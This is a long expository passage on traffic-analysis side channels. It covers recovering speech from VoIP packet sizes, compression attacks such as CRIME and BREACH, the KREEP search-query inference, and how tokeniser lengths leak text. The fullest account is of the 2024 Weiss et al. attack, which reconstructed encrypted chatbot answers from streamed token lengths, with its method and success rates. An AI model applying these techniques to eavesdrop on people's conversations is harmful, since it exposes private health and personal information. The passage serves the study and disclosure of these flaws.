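Given the correct boundaries between sounds, the system used packet sizes to label 45% of the sounds correctly. Software that works on the audio itself reached 77% on the same collection of recordings, and expert human listeners reached 69%. The system was therefore more than half as accurate as the audio software, but an average English word has several sounds, and a system that gets fewer than half of them right has to rely heavily on its dictionary and its model of word order.

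White and colleagues graded the transcripts with METEOR, a scoring system for machine translation that compares a text with a reference version. Scores above 0.5 usually mean that a translation is understandable. The results depended greatly on which sentences they tested:

- Every speaker in the TIMIT collection reads the same two stock sentences. For "She had your dark suit in greasy wash water all year", 91% of the transcripts scored above 0.5, and for "Don't ask me to carry an oily rag like that", 98% did. The system had learned from other people reading the same sentence.
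- For sentences in general, only 2.3% scored above 0.5.

Some of the best transcripts in the general test were still close to the original sentences. "Change involves the displacement of form" became "Codes involves the displacement of aim", "Artificial intelligence is for real" became "Artificial intelligence is carry all", and "Honey, he whispered" became "Jar, he whispered".

Even the general test gave the system the correct boundaries between sounds and between words. In a small trial without those boundaries, the best tenth of the transcripts averaged 0.19, compared with more than 0.45 in the general test. The researchers expected better methods to close some of this gap, but in 2011 an observer could not have read much of a real call.

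### Compression as a leak

Compressing a message before encrypting it can reveal information about the text, because more predictable text compresses to a shorter message and encryption does not hide the difference in length. Shannon's theory nevertheless seems to recommend compressing first, since compression removes redundancy.

Most general-purpose compression combines two methods. One replaces repeated strings with pointers to their first occurrence. Suppose a program does this for every repeat of at least four characters and each pointer takes up as much space as three characters. Both of these messages are 35 characters long:

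`the gate is shut. the gate is open.`

`the gate is shut. the door is open.`

In the first message, a single pointer replaces the second "the gate is ", which leaves 18 + 3 + 5 = 26 characters. In the second, the program can replace only "the " and " is ", which leaves 18 + 3 + 4 + 3 + 5 = 33. After encryption, an observer can still tell from the lengths that one message contains more repetition.

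The other method, Huffman coding, gives common symbols short codes and rare symbols long ones. To build the code, the program joins the two rarest symbols into a group, treats the group as a single symbol, and repeats this until everything is in one group. Each join adds one binary digit to the codes of the symbols inside. For a language with just four letters, the result might be:

| Letter | Share of text | Code | Bits |
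|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| T | 1/4 | 10 | 2 |
| A | 1/8 | 110 | 3 |
| S | 1/8 | 111 | 3 |

The average is 1.75 bits a letter, compared with 2 bits if all four codes had the same length. TEES, TEST and SEAT are all four letters long, but they compress to 7, 8 and 9 bits. Real messages round up to whole bytes, so an observer would see one byte for TEES and TEST and two for SEAT.

*Compression side channel* (Kelsey, 2001), a message to a cryptography mailing list, described how much an outsider could learn from the lengths of compressed messages. Kelsey published the work as *Compression and Information Leakage of Plaintext* (2002). An observer who only watches can estimate how repetitive a stream of messages is. Someone who can also insert text into the messages before compression can learn far more, by using the compression to test guesses about the rest of the message.

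Suppose a message contains the secret `code=7294` and an attacker can put a short text in front of it. If the attacker inserts `code=1`, the compression program from the first example can replace only "code=" in the secret. If the attacker inserts `code=7`, the program can replace "code=7", and the output is one character shorter. A four-digit code has 10,000 possible values, but an attacker who can confirm one digit at a time needs at most 40 guesses. In real compression, other parts of the message also affect the length, but Kelsey still recovered random 16-digit and 32-digit PINs in experiments with a few thousand chosen texts. The right PIN was among his top 20 candidates 60 to 70% of the time.

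The attacker also benefits because the secret, like the key of a substitution cipher, stays the same while the attacker gathers evidence. An observer of a phone call, by contrast, gets only one series of packet sizes for each thing the callers say.

Kelsey thought most of these attacks were "out in academic-land". Web browsers made them practical. A browser adds a *cookie*, text that can prove the user has logged in, to every request it sends to a site. If the user has a malicious page open, that page can make the browser send requests to the same site containing text the attacker has chosen. The attacker never sees the cookie but can measure the size of the encrypted requests if they cross a network the attacker can watch. CRIME, an attack that Juliano Rizzo and Thai Duong presented in 2012, used this against the compression then built into TLS. BREACH, which followed in 2013, targeted the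 separate compression that web servers apply to their pages, and worked on pages that contained both a secret and some text from the user's request. Packt's *Compression-based attacks* lists two more attacks of this type, TIME and HEIST, and dates all four between 2012 and 2016.

*Protecting encrypted cookies from compression side-channel attacks* reports that the general advice was to switch compression off. TLS has since dropped it, but web servers still compress pages because it saves so much traffic. The paper examines two ways to keep compression while protecting secrets. One is to leave the secrets uncompressed, much as a reply to Kelsey signed Hadmut had suggested in 2001. The other is to compress with a dictionary fixed in advance, so that nothing an attacker inserts can change how the secret compresses.

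A fixed scheme stops guesses from affecting the secret, but the total length can still leak information. Ben Laurie had also warned Kelsey's readers that an observer who knows the code and a text's original length can work backwards from how much the text shrank. With the four-letter code above, for example, someone who knows that a message has four letters and takes two bytes can rule out TEES and TEST.

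### Search suggestions

Search engines later created almost exactly the situation Laurie described. Many suggest completions as the user types a query, so the browser sends a request after each keystroke. An observer can therefore count the characters in the query, time the gaps between keystrokes and measure how much each character adds to the size of the request. *What Are You Searching For?* (Monaco, 2019) combined these clues in an attack called KREEP.

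The size of each request depends on a Huffman code. The designers of HTTP/2, the 2015 version of the web's basic protocol, knew about CRIME and chose a fixed code for the text in request headers instead of a method that looks for repeated fragments. The letters "a", "c", "e", "o" and "t" take 5 bits each, "d" and "g" take 6, and "q" and "z" take 7. The word "cat" therefore needs 15 bits and "dog" needs 17, so "dog" takes one more byte if both words start at the beginning of a byte. A space is easier to spot. Web addresses can't contain one, so the browser may write it as the three characters `%20`, which take 16 bits. The request then grows by two bytes, which shows where one word ends and the next begins.

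The attack combines what Monaco's slides call "multiple independent weak predictors": the escaped spaces, the compressed sizes, the time between key presses and the patterns of English. KREEP first picks out the packets that belong to keystrokes and splits the query into words. It then removes the dictionary words that don't fit. The slides show "and", "are" and "the" among the candidates for a three-letter word, and "lazy", "onto" and "that" for a four-letter one. KREEP scores the remaining words and looks for the most plausible combinations with a *beam search*, which builds a query word by word and keeps only a limited number of the best partial queries at each step.

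Monaco showed that the attack works on two popular search engines despite their encryption. But it assumes that the user types only lower-case English letters and spaces and never makes or corrects a mistake. A backspace breaks the link between the number of requests and the number of letters, and searches often contain digits.

### Short contexts and fixed word lists

KREEP and the speech transcripts both relied on a model of English to choose among words that fitted the measurements, so their errors partly reflect how little context such models could use. To help choose words, White and colleagues counted three-word sequences in the Brown corpus, a collection of about a million words of American English. Their main pronunciation dictionary covered more than 90,000 words, which can form over 700 trillion three-word sequences, but a million-word corpus contains at most a million of them.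 The corpus therefore provided no direct evidence about nearly all possible sequences, and counting longer ones would have made the shortage worse.

Three words are often too few to determine which word is correct. In the chatbot's reply about a rash, the reconstruction had "feel like" where the original had "look like". That word comes eight words after "rash", too far for a three-word model, which would choose it using only "does it". The language models that researchers applied to chatbot traffic in 2024 could use the whole sentence and the ones before it. The hidden Markov model for SSH used even less context than a three-word model, considering only adjacent pairs of keys. This was enough for random passwords because they have no patterns spanning more keys.

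The word lists set another limit. Wright and colleagues could find only sentences they had already thought to look for. KREEP and the speech transcription systems could produce only words in their dictionaries, which cover common words well but omit many surnames, street names and drug names. If a caller mentioned an unlisted surname, the system could at best substitute the closest-sounding dictionary word.

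## From words to subword tokens: what lengths and frequencies reveal

A language model's vocabulary is a fixed list of tokens, usually tens or hundreds of thousands. The model can build any word from these smaller pieces, so it isn't limited to a fixed word list as KREEP and the speech systems were. An observer may therefore see several lengths for a single word.

### Building a vocabulary by merging

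Most models get their vocabulary from *byte-pair encoding*, which Gage published in 1994 as a way to compress data. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015) adapted it to text. The procedure starts with a sample of text broken into single characters. It finds the pair of neighbouring symbols that occurs most often, merges that pair into a new symbol wherever it appears, and counts again. It stops when the vocabulary reaches a size the designer chose. That size equals the number of different characters plus the number of merges.

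Suppose the sample has only sixteen words: "the" six times, "of" four times, "with" twice, and "this", "on", "then" and "rash" once each. If "_" stands for the space before each word, the sample is 64 characters long and uses twelve different characters. The most common pair is "t" followed by "h", which occurs ten times.

| Merge | Most common pair | Occurrences | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | t + h | 10 | th |
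| 2 | _ + th | 8 | _th |
| 3 | _th + e | 7 | _the |
| 4 | _ + o | 5 | _o |
| 5 | _o + f | 4 | _of |

The procedure stops here, at the chosen size of 17. The two most common words are now single tokens. "Then" consists of "_the" and "n", "with" still takes four tokens, and "rash" is still split into five single characters. The sample has shrunk from 64 symbols to 30 tokens. An observer who could measure the length of each token would see 4 for "the", 3 for "of", 4 and 1 for "then", and five 1s for "rash".

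The 2015 paper marked the end of each word, whereas most current chatbots attach the space to the beginning of the word, as in this example. The paper also never merged symbols across a word boundary, so a common phrase such as "of the" stayed as separate words. GPT models start from bytes instead of letters, so they can represent any text a computer can store, including emoji and code.

Real vocabularies are built with tens of thousands of merges or more, so they contain many more whole words. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (Roberts, Han and Albanie, 2026) compared the tokenisers, the software that splits text into tokens, of ten current model families and tested the rule of thumb that a token is about three quarters of a word. For the 5,000 most frequent English words, the Claude and Gemini tokenisers encoded well above 0.75 words per token. For 10,000 words picked at random from a dictionary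 database, the figure was only 0.35 to 0.45, so a typical word took between two and three tokens. "Antidisestablishmentarianism" took four to nine, depending on the tokeniser.

### From letters to Zipf's law

Letter frequencies do not follow Zipf's law. In Shannon's table, T is about four fifths as common as E, but if the law held exactly, it would be half as common. There are also too few letters to form a long tail of rare ones, as words do.

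Merging changes both the lengths and the frequencies of symbols. Each merge replaces some adjacent occurrences of two symbols with a new, longer symbol, so the original two become less common. In the sixteen-word sample, "t" is the third most common symbol at first, but after merging it never occurs on its own because every "t" is part of a longer token. Thousands of merges produce a few very common tokens and many rare ones.

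*A path to natural language through tokenisation and transformers* follows this process on a collection of film reviews, adding one token at a time and fitting Zipf's law after each stage. The exponent $\alpha$ moved towards 1 as merges accumulated, and by the end almost all the tokens lay on the line the law predicts. Token entropy rose steeply over the first several hundred merges, then slowly, because later merges mostly add tokens too rare to affect the average much.

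Language model designers have a reason to choose a vocabulary whose token frequencies follow Zipf's law. *Pre-trained Models Perform the Best When Token Distributions Follow Zipf's Law* (He, Zeng and Jiang, 2025) reports that models trained on language, genetic sequences and chemical data performed best when token frequencies came closest to the law. The vocabularies that suit a model therefore also tend to have the uneven frequencies that help an observer guess the text.

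Erdogan, Gorle and colleagues (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on LLM Tokenizers*, measured how uneven token frequencies are. If all tokens in a 16,000-token vocabulary were equally common, the entropy would be 14 bits per token. In English web text, it was about 10.5 bits for a tokeniser trained on 100 million characters.

Erdogan and colleagues also estimated the entropy of a token when the three or four tokens before it are known, and got nearly zero. That is almost certainly too low. Their test text had ten million characters, so most sequences of four or five tokens in it appear only once, which makes them look perfectly predictable. Zhong and colleagues scored Reddit stories with a language model and got 3.7 bits per token, which is more realistic, although they used a different tokeniser and a different kind of text.

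### How much a length reveals

Let $T$ be a token and $L$ its length. As with the gaps between keystrokes, the information in a length is a reduction in entropy, which can be written in either direction:

$$I(T;L) = H(T) - H(T \mid L) = H(L) - H(L \mid T).$$

Anyone who knows the token also knows its length, so $H(L \mid T) = 0$ and

$$I(T;L) = H(L).$$

The more token lengths vary, the more an observer can learn from them. This would range from nothing, if all tokens had the same length, to the entire text, if each token in the vocabulary had a unique length.

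Imagine a language with five words, "the" with probability 0.4, "of" and "and" with 0.2 each, and "rash" and "itch" with 0.1 each. The entropy of a word is

$$H(T) = 0.4\log_2\tfrac{1}{0.4} + 2 \times 0.2\log_2\tfrac{1}{0.2} + 2 \times 0.1\log_2\tfrac{1}{0.1} \approx 2.12 \text{ bits}.$$

Counting the leading space, the words have only three different lengths:

| Length | Words | How often it occurs | Uncertainty left |
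|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | of | 20% | 0 bits |
| 4 | the, and | 60% | 0.92 bits |
| 5 | rash, itch | 20% | 1 bit |

The entropy of the length is

$$H(L) = 0.6\log_2\tfrac{1}{0.6} + 2 \times 0.2\log_2\tfrac{1}{0.2} \approx 1.37 \text{ bits},$$

so the length supplies about 65% of the information needed to identify the word. An observer who always guesses the most likely word would be right 40% of the time without the length and 70% of the time with it. The improvement is uneven, though. A length of 3 identifies "of" outright, and a length of 4 makes "the" a good guess. A length of 5 shows that the text mentions a skin complaint, but the observer can only toss a coin to decide which one.

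Real vocabularies have far more tokens but not many more lengths. Bommarito, Katz and Bommarito (2025) counted the tokens of each length in several vocabularies in *KL3M Tokenizers*. By their counts, 91.5% of the tokens in the vocabulary of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, have ten characters or fewer. Even if a text used all lengths from one to twelve equally often, $H(L)$ would be only $\log_2 12 \approx 3.6$ bits. Erdogan and colleagues measured 10.5 bits for a token, so its length alone can supply at most about a third of the information needed to identify it.

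Short lengths help more than long ones because frequent words tend to be shorter. This is the law of abbreviation, a second regularity named after Zipf. *Compression and the origins of Zipf's law for word frequencies* (Ferrer-i-Cancho, 2016) relates it to efficient coding. In an ideal code with an alphabet of $N$ letters, a word with probability $p$ has a length of about $-\log_N p$, much as Huffman coding gives common letters short codes. Real languages are not perfect codes, so their word lengths only tend to follow this pattern.

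### Lengths in context

An observer with a good model of the language doesn't need 10.5 bits for every token, because the surrounding words already supply most of them. If $C$ is the text so far, then

$$H(T \mid C, L) = H(T \mid C) - H(L \mid C).$$

The last term is the uncertainty about the next length for someone who knows the text so far. In the chatbot's reply about a rash, the word after "what does it look" is almost certainly "like", so its length is also almost certain and measuring it adds almost nothing. Lengths help most where several words of different lengths would fit.

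For a passage of $n$ tokens, the same reasoning gives

$$H(T_1,\dots,T_n \mid L_1,\dots,L_n) = H(T_1,\dots,T_n) - H(L_1,\dots,L_n).$$

The second term on the right is smaller than $n$ times the entropy of a single length, because the lengths of nearby words are related. To measure this effect, Kalimeri, Constantoudis and colleagues (2014), in *Entropy analysis of word-length series of natural language texts*, replaced every word with its length and compared the resulting series with shuffled versions. A companion study, *Word-length entropies and correlations of natural language written texts* (2014), examined the short-range relations in more detail. The entropy of the lengths also varied by language and genre, which Kalimeri and colleagues attribute to differences in how evenly texts use words of five to ten letters.

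The formula also shows why a longer recording doesn't necessarily let an observer recover the text. If each token had 3.7 bits of uncertainty in context and its length removed 2.7 of them, one bit per token would remain. A twenty-token sentence would then have about a million equally plausible readings, and a forty-token sentence about a trillion. An observer of token lengths can expect to recover the full text only where it is so predictable in context that the lengths remove nearly all of the remaining uncertainty.

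### What splitting adds and hides

Splitting a rare word can make it easier to identify. Suppose the tokeniser for the five-word language broke "itch" into "_it" and "ch", with lengths of 3 and 2. No other word produces a 2, so the observer could recognise "itch". That would leave "rash" as the only word with a length of 5, so the observer would know both sensitive words for certain and would confuse only "the" with "and". The lengths would supply 1.57 of the 2.12 bits instead of 1.37.

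In a real vocabulary the effect is weaker, but some rare words have unusual patterns. The GPT-4o and Llama 3 tokenisers split "EBITDA", a measure of company earnings, into "EB", "IT" and "DA". Three two-character tokens rarely come in a row in ordinary English, where such a token is usually a one-letter word with its space, such as "a" or "I". Bommarito and colleagues also found that GPT-4o's tokeniser needs three tokens for "certiorari", a type of court order. An observer with a list of legal terms could work out each term's pattern in advance.

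Most punctuation marks are tokens of one character, while even the shortest English word normally has two because its token includes the preceding space. This lets an observer estimate where sentences end, although not every one-character token is punctuation. In the phrase "increased by 14.3%", GPT-4o's tokeniser treats the space before the number as a separate token, followed by "14", ".", "3" and "%". The lengths 1, 2, 1, 1, 1 suggest a percentage with one decimal place. 87.6% would produce the same lengths, so the observer learns only the number's format.

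Splits can also mislead an observer, because a fragment of a rare word can have the same length as a common word. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *NETECHO*, give the example of "severability". DeepSeek's tokeniser splits it into "sever" and "ability" (lengths 5 and 7), while the GPT tokeniser they examined splits it into "se", "ver" and "ability" (2, 3 and 7). In the middle of a sentence, where a word's token includes the space before it, "this clause" would also produce 5 and 7, and "I am afraid" would produce 2, 3 and 7.

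An observer who interpreted a DeepSeek answer with GPT's tokeniser would wrongly rule out "severability". This mistake is usually avoidable, because someone who knows which company's chatbot a person is using can often work out the right tokeniser. Weiss and colleagues note that the major companies don't keep their tokenisers secret, since programmers need them to use the services, and Roberts and colleagues found that the models in a family often share a tokeniser.

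One error in Weiss and colleagues' reconstructions may come from this kind of confusion. The original answer recommended courses for developing "transferable skills", but the reconstruction had "language and skills". The researchers say their model ignored some of the measured lengths to keep the sentence grammatical. But if the tokeniser split the word into "transfer" and "able", the lengths were 9 and 4, counting the space before "transfer". "Language" and "and" have the same lengths when their leading spaces are counted. In that case the reconstruction matched the measurements exactly, and the observer could not tell that "able" was the end of a word.

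### Larger vocabularies

Most studies of tokenisers count tokens instead of measuring the entropy of their lengths, so the effect of vocabulary size on an observer has to be inferred. A larger vocabulary has more whole words and fewer fragments. Its longest tokens are also longer, since each merge joins two existing tokens, as *Tokens, the oft-overlooked appetizer* (2024) points out. The observer therefore gets fewer measurements from the same text but is less confused by fragments.

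More tokens also share each length in a larger vocabulary. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and Llama 3 has about 128,000, but lengths are distributed similarly in both. Five-character tokens make up 14.5% of GPT-2's vocabulary (about 7,300 tokens) and 13.4% of Llama 3's (about 17,000).

A larger token vocabulary probably makes less difference for ordinary English than its size suggests. Bommarito and colleagues found that Llama 3's tokeniser produced only 2% fewer tokens than GPT-2's on general text, so most of its extra entries were seldom used. An observer who knows the text is in English can largely ignore tokens that occur mainly in computer code or other languages. Erdogan and colleagues similarly found that, among four OpenAI tokenisers, the newer ones did much better than the older ones on computer code but only slightly better on news and mathematics.

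A vocabulary built for one field can change the result much more. Bommarito and colleagues trained a tokeniser on legal, financial and government documents, and it kept both "certiorari" and "EBITDA" whole. Keeping such terms whole reduces the computation needed to run the model on legal and financial documents. It also removes the distinctive patterns of fragments, so an observer would see "certiorari" only as one long token among many.

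### Other languages

An observer needs a broadly similar amount of information to identify a word in most languages. *The word entropy of natural languages* (2016) estimated word entropy in texts from 1,001 languages. The average was 9.26 bits from word frequencies alone, and most languages fell between 7 and 12. Accounting for context reduced the average to 5.97 bits.

The observer's measurements vary much more between languages, because tokenisers split some into smaller pieces than others. Erdogan and colleagues compared OpenAI's tokenisers with one designed for over 100 languages. All the tokenisers performed about equally well on English, German, French and Spanish, while the OpenAI ones split Turkish words somewhat more. For Hindi, Japanese and Chinese, most of the OpenAI tokenisers produced several times as many tokens as the multilingual one. The newest, which OpenAI introduced with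 GPT-4o, closed most of that gap.

*Broken-Token* (2025) gives an extreme example in which GPT-2's tokeniser splits a three-character Chinese question into six tokens. Each character takes three bytes in UTF-8, so the six tokens share nine bytes and some contain only part of a character. If every token had one, two or three bytes, its length could reveal at most $\log_2 3 \approx 1.6$ bits. The observer would get more measurements, but each would reveal less. The lengths would also be partly redundant, because every character takes three bytes.

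Newer tokenisers include more whole words and characters from these languages, so this example is weak evidence about current chatbots. But some languages still need more tokens than others, and *Time Will Tell* (2024) uses this difference to infer the language of a text from the number of tokens in a model's output, without measuring any individual lengths.

### Common words and private information

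Recovering the few common words that make up much of any text reveals its grammatical structure, but the private information in a sentence is often in the other words.

Several of Weiss and colleagues' reconstructions show the difference. One answer began by saying that certain foods can help with "mental focus and productivity". The reconstruction got the opening right but continued with "weight loss and inflammation". Seven of its ten words were correct, and an observer would know that someone had asked about diet but would have the wrong idea of why. Another reconstruction correctly began "I would suggest the following strategies for" but turned advice for "team leaders" into advice for "film studios", a phrase with the same word lengths.

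Rare words are not always safe. Weiss and colleagues report that their system often recovered "Yellowstone National Park" and "The Road Not Taken" perfectly, whatever the rest of the text was about. "Yellowstone" is a rare word, but few other phrases with the same series of lengths are nearly as familiar, and an observer who guesses one part of the name can fill in the rest. The system also reconstructed a whole sentence about how Greece's economic crisis affected small businesses in Athens, although its training examples did not cover the subject.

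How easily a word can be guessed from its length depends on how many other words of that length would plausibly fit in the same place. The word's overall frequency is a poor guide to this. "Park" is easy to guess after "Yellowstone National", even though it is much rarer than "the". Many parts of the body and aspects of health could follow "a harmful effect on", and the lengths rule out only some of them.

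When there are only two or three possible answers, an observer may need just one length to identify the right one. "Benign" has six letters and "malignant" has nine, so someone who knew that a message reported a biopsy result could tell which word it contained. "Positive" and "negative" both have eight letters, so word length would not help an observer learn the result of an infection test.

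## Reading chatbot answers from token lengths, 2024

Weiss and colleagues were the first to reconstruct chatbot answers from token lengths. They needed only a list of the lengths, plus language models trained on many answers in the chatbot's style. In an article that Ben-Gurion University reproduced on its website, Yisroel Mirsky, the head of their laboratory, compared the task to solving a puzzle on the television show *Wheel of Fortune* when the puzzle is a whole paragraph and "none of the characters have been revealed".

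The group warned the companies on 1 February 2024 and disclosed the flaw publicly on 14 March. By then, most of the companies had changed how they sent text. *USENIX Security ’24 Artifact Appendix* (Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues, 2024) confirms that OpenAI fixed the flaw. The results below therefore describe chatbots as they worked in early 2024.

### From message sizes to sentences

Whenever ChatGPT or Microsoft's Copilot produced a new token, the server sent the whole answer so far. If $|m_i|$ is the size of message $i$, the length of token $i$ is

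$$t_i = |m_i| - |m_{i-1}| .$$

In the answer about the rash, the text grows from 1 character ("I") to 6 ("I need"), 11 ("I need more") and 19 ("I need more details"). The differences are 5, 5 and 8. No message comes before the first token, so the observer must know the size of the fixed wrapper around the text to find that token's length.

Answers in the study averaged about 220 tokens, and the researchers next divided each list of lengths into pieces close to a sentence long. They cut the list after every 1, since one-character tokens are almost always punctuation. Commas and full stops are both one character long, so many pieces are only parts of sentences. The researchers joined any piece of fewer than ten tokens to the next one.

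Applied literally, this rule would split the rash answer in the middle of a sentence. The opening "I" also has a length of 1, because no space precedes it, and the first sentence has only eight tokens. The first segment would therefore run on to "Where is it," and the second would be "and what does it look like?" The paper's illustration divides the answer at the full stop, which is easier to follow. Cuts like this do limited harm because the researchers split their training examples by the same rule, so the models could learn to handle them.

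Some layouts are also recognisable. A colon and two line breaks form a single three-character token, and the "1" and the full stop that follow are separate tokens of one character each. The lengths 3, 1, 1 therefore suggest the start of a numbered list.

### One model for the opening and one for the rest

Weiss and colleagues treated the problem as translation from lengths into English. They started with T5, a language model that Google had trained to turn one text into another, and added a new symbol to its vocabulary for each token length. Then they trained it further on pairs of length lists and answers. One pair would be the first sentence about the rash and its eight lengths. Anyone with an answer can easily make such a pair by running a tokeniser on it and counting the characters in each token.

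With enough pairs, the model learns to estimate $P(x \mid T)$, the probability of a text given its trace, without calculating the two factors in Bayes's rule separately. Its output is not constrained to match every length.

The researchers trained two such models because chatbots tend to open their answers differently from how they continue them. An opening might be "Here are some common mindfulness practices for managing stress:", while later sentences mostly give information. The first model sees only the lengths $T_0$ of the first segment. The second handles each later segment $i$ and also sees the text guessed for the previous one:

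$$\hat{R}_0 = \arg\max_R P(R \mid T_0), \qquad \hat{R}_i = \arg\max_R P(R \mid T_i, \hat{R}_{i-1}).$$

Here $\hat{R}$ is the reconstruction, and "arg max" means the text with the highest probability. In practice, each model generates several candidates, and the program keeps the one with the highest probability under that model. This candidate was usually the best or close to it.

In the rash example, the second model receives the first guess, "I need some details about your rash", along with the token lengths of the next sentence. The mistake in "some details" does no harm because the useful word, "rash", is correct. If the first model had guessed "case" instead of "rash", the second would have had a misleading context.

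Simpler approaches did much worse. Weiss and colleagues considered the short-memory models behind earlier attacks such as KREEP, but these could not handle a vocabulary full of names and dates. They also described the task to GPT-4 Turbo, with a solved example, and asked it for a sentence that fitted the lengths. In a third approach, an existing version of T5 built the sentence one token at a time, always choosing the most probable token of the right length. The result matches every measured length, but an early choice can lead to a sentence that no chatbot would write.

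### The test answers

The training and test data came from UltraChat, a public collection of 1.5 million conversations. Weiss and colleagues used the part with general questions, about 570,000 conversations, and took only the first answer from each. They set aside 10,000 answers for testing.

These questions come from conversations between two copies of ChatGPT, one of which played the user. *Enhancing Chat Language Models by Scaling High-quality Instructional Conversations* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes how the collection was built. ChatGPT listed 30 broad topics and divided each into 30 to 50 subtopics. It then wrote ten questions on each subtopic and ten more based on each of those. Other questions concerned the 10,000 people, places and things in the Wikidata database that Wikipedia articles mention most often.

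A question in the test set could therefore have many similar questions in the training set. Weiss and colleagues removed test questions that contained all the same words as a training question or shared its first eight words. This filter catches near-copies, but it would keep a test question about how alcohol affects the liver even if the training set had one about how alcohol affects sleep. The questions are also tidier than those of real users, who make typing errors and mention their relatives by name.

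Sources disagree about which model wrote the answers. Weiss and colleagues attribute them to GPT-4, but Ding and colleagues call the model "ChatGPT Turbo". *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023), which describes a chatbot trained on the same data, identifies the model as GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is older than GPT-4. The main results therefore probably describe the style of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

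### How much the models recovered

The paper's summary reports that the attack accurately reconstructed 27% of answers and revealed the topic of 53%. Both figures are for the first segment of an answer. The results for longer stretches are lower:

| Part of the answer | Topic recovered (similarity above 0.5) | Close match (above 0.9) | Every character right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First segment | 52.8% | 27.1% | 12.9% |
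| First two segments | 44.8% | 20.0% | 6.5% |
| First five | 38.5% | 13.9% | 2.7% |
| First ten | 37.5% | 10.7% | 1.5% |
| Whole answer | 38.0% | 8.8% | 1.1% |

Early news reports gave slightly different numbers, 29% and 55%, which come from the preprint that Weiss and colleagues released in March 2024. Some reports also misread these numbers, such as the excerpt in OODA Loop's *Hackers can read private AI assistant chats even though they’re encrypted*, which describes the 29% as "perfect word accuracy" although it refers to close matches. In the final paper, the attack recovered the first segment exactly in about one case in eight, and the whole answer in about one in a hundred.

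The share of recovered topics stops falling after about five segments, while the share of exact matches keeps shrinking. One wrong word rules out an exact match, and an average answer has more than twelve segments. The topic is easier to recover because a long answer keeps returning to the same subject.

If the similarity of the first segment was above 0.6, the reconstruction of the whole answer generally passed the test too. A bad first segment gives the second model the wrong context, and its mistakes then become the context for the next segment. But when the first segment scored below 0.4, the overall score tended to improve as the model worked through more of the answer, so later lengths could partly correct a bad start.

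One of the paper's full-length examples is an answer about self-compassion, written as a numbered list. The reconstruction has all six headings almost word for word, including "Practice mindfulness", "Accept your imperfections" and "Seek support", although it misnumbers some of them. The explanations under the headings are less accurate. Advice to reframe thoughts "instead of being self-critical or negative" became advice for someone "going into a battle or argument". The reconstruction's similarity to the original was 0.93.

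Another answer discussed how universities can give underrepresented groups fair access to leadership opportunities, and recommended "affirmative action programs". The reconstruction discussed institutions and employment opportunities, and recommended "progressive hiring policies". Each word in that phrase has the same length as the word it replaced, as do "institutions" and "employment". The similarity was 0.80. An observer would learn that the user had asked about fairness towards underrepresented groups, but would think the question was about jobs.

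### Missing and combined lengths

The researchers also tested the attack under the conditions they found in OpenAI and Microsoft traffic, where some token lengths were missing or merged with others. They trained new versions of their models on lists of token lengths with the same defects. For the first segment, the attack succeeded 53.0% of the time on the customised chatbots in OpenAI's marketplace, 38.2% on ChatGPT in a browser and 40.9% on Copilot. Copilot's first message had a wrapper of variable size, which hid the lengths of the first two tokens.

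Servers sometimes put several tokens in one message, and OpenAI's servers did this more often at some times of day than at others. In the average case, this grouping lowered the three success rates to 50.3%, 35.6% and about 30%. Copilot ran on an OpenAI model, so the result for Copilot is only modest evidence that a model trained on one chatbot's answers works on another's.

OpenAI's API was much harder to attack because it sent tokens in pairs. The success rate was 17.7%, and only 5.1% of reconstructions were close matches. Pairing changes the lengths for "I need more details about your rash." from 1, 5, 5, 8, 6, 5, 5, 1 to 6, 13, 11, 6. "I need" and "rash." now have the same length, and the full stop no longer shows up separately. Each total also fits many more combinations. For example, "your rash" and "the liver" both total 10 with their spaces. Zhang and colleagues report that OpenAI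 later replaced the fixed pairs with groups of varying size, which the 2024 models were not trained to handle.

### Why stock phrases matter

Weiss and colleagues also trained a model on ordinary web pages instead of chatbot answers. Tested on the same kind of length lists, it succeeded on about 5% of first segments, compared with 53% for the model trained on chatbot answers and 0.07% for an untrained baseline. The web-trained model even did worse than the chatbot-trained one did with paired tokens, so knowing how the chatbot writes helped the observer more than knowing each token's length separately.

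"As an AI language model," a common opening for chatbot answers in 2023, has the token lengths 2, 3, 3, 9, 6, 1, and so does "It is an original novel,". Someone who knows only general English might prefer the second, which could begin a sentence in a book review, but someone who has read a few hundred chatbot answers would choose the first at once.

Tunstall and colleagues found the same pattern in their own chatbot. After they trained it on UltraChat, it tended to begin answers with phrases such as "I don't have personal experiences", even when the question was "How do I clean my car?" They had to filter the data to stop this. Their account is independent evidence because they were not studying side channels.

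Weiss and colleagues found their model particularly good at inferring four kinds of text: chatbots' usual warnings about what they can't do, their templates for particular requests (such as "Certainly! Here's a simple and classic recipe for"), list layouts, and familiar names such as "Yellowstone National Park". They add that refusals could be revealing too, although their data contained none. A refusal can repeat what the user wanted, as when a chatbot says it can't help with content for phishing.

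The paper calls its use of sample answers a "known-plaintext attack". In cryptography, that term usually means using a message and its encrypted form to find the key or read other messages. The sample answers are closer to Shannon's probable words and reveal nothing about a key.

A warning such as "As an AI language model," contains nothing private, but it helps the observer because it accounts for a run of token lengths and leaves fewer words to guess. The text after it also often restates the question. In "The most common signs and symptoms of depression in young adults include:", the wording is familiar except for the two details that matter, the illness and the age group.

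Chatbots are this predictable partly because of *alignment training*, the later stage of training that turns a general text predictor into a helpful assistant. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured its effect in open models, mainly from Meta's Llama family. They calculated the effective number of plausible next tokens, which is the number of equally likely options that would have the same entropy. Alignment training reduced this number by a factor of two to five overall, but the reduction could be much larger at the beginning of an answer, from about 12 to 1.2. If those figures held for ten tokens, the number of plausible openings would drop from $12^{10}$, or about 62 billion, to $1.2^{10}$, or about six.

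These are the options for a model that has read the user's question, and an observer has not. For an answer $A$ and a question $Q$,

$$H(A) = H(A \mid Q) + I(A;Q).$$

The first term on the right is how much the chatbot's answer can still vary once the question is fixed. The second is how much the answer reveals about the question. Alignment training shrinks the first term, so a larger share of the observer's remaining uncertainty is about what the user asked. If a chatbot gave exactly one answer to each question, the observer would only have to work out which question the user asked.

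Yang and colleagues also found that text usually becomes more predictable as an answer goes on. This is compatible with the attack's lower success rates for later segments, because their measurement assumes that all the preceding text is known, while the attack's second model has only a guess at the previous segment.

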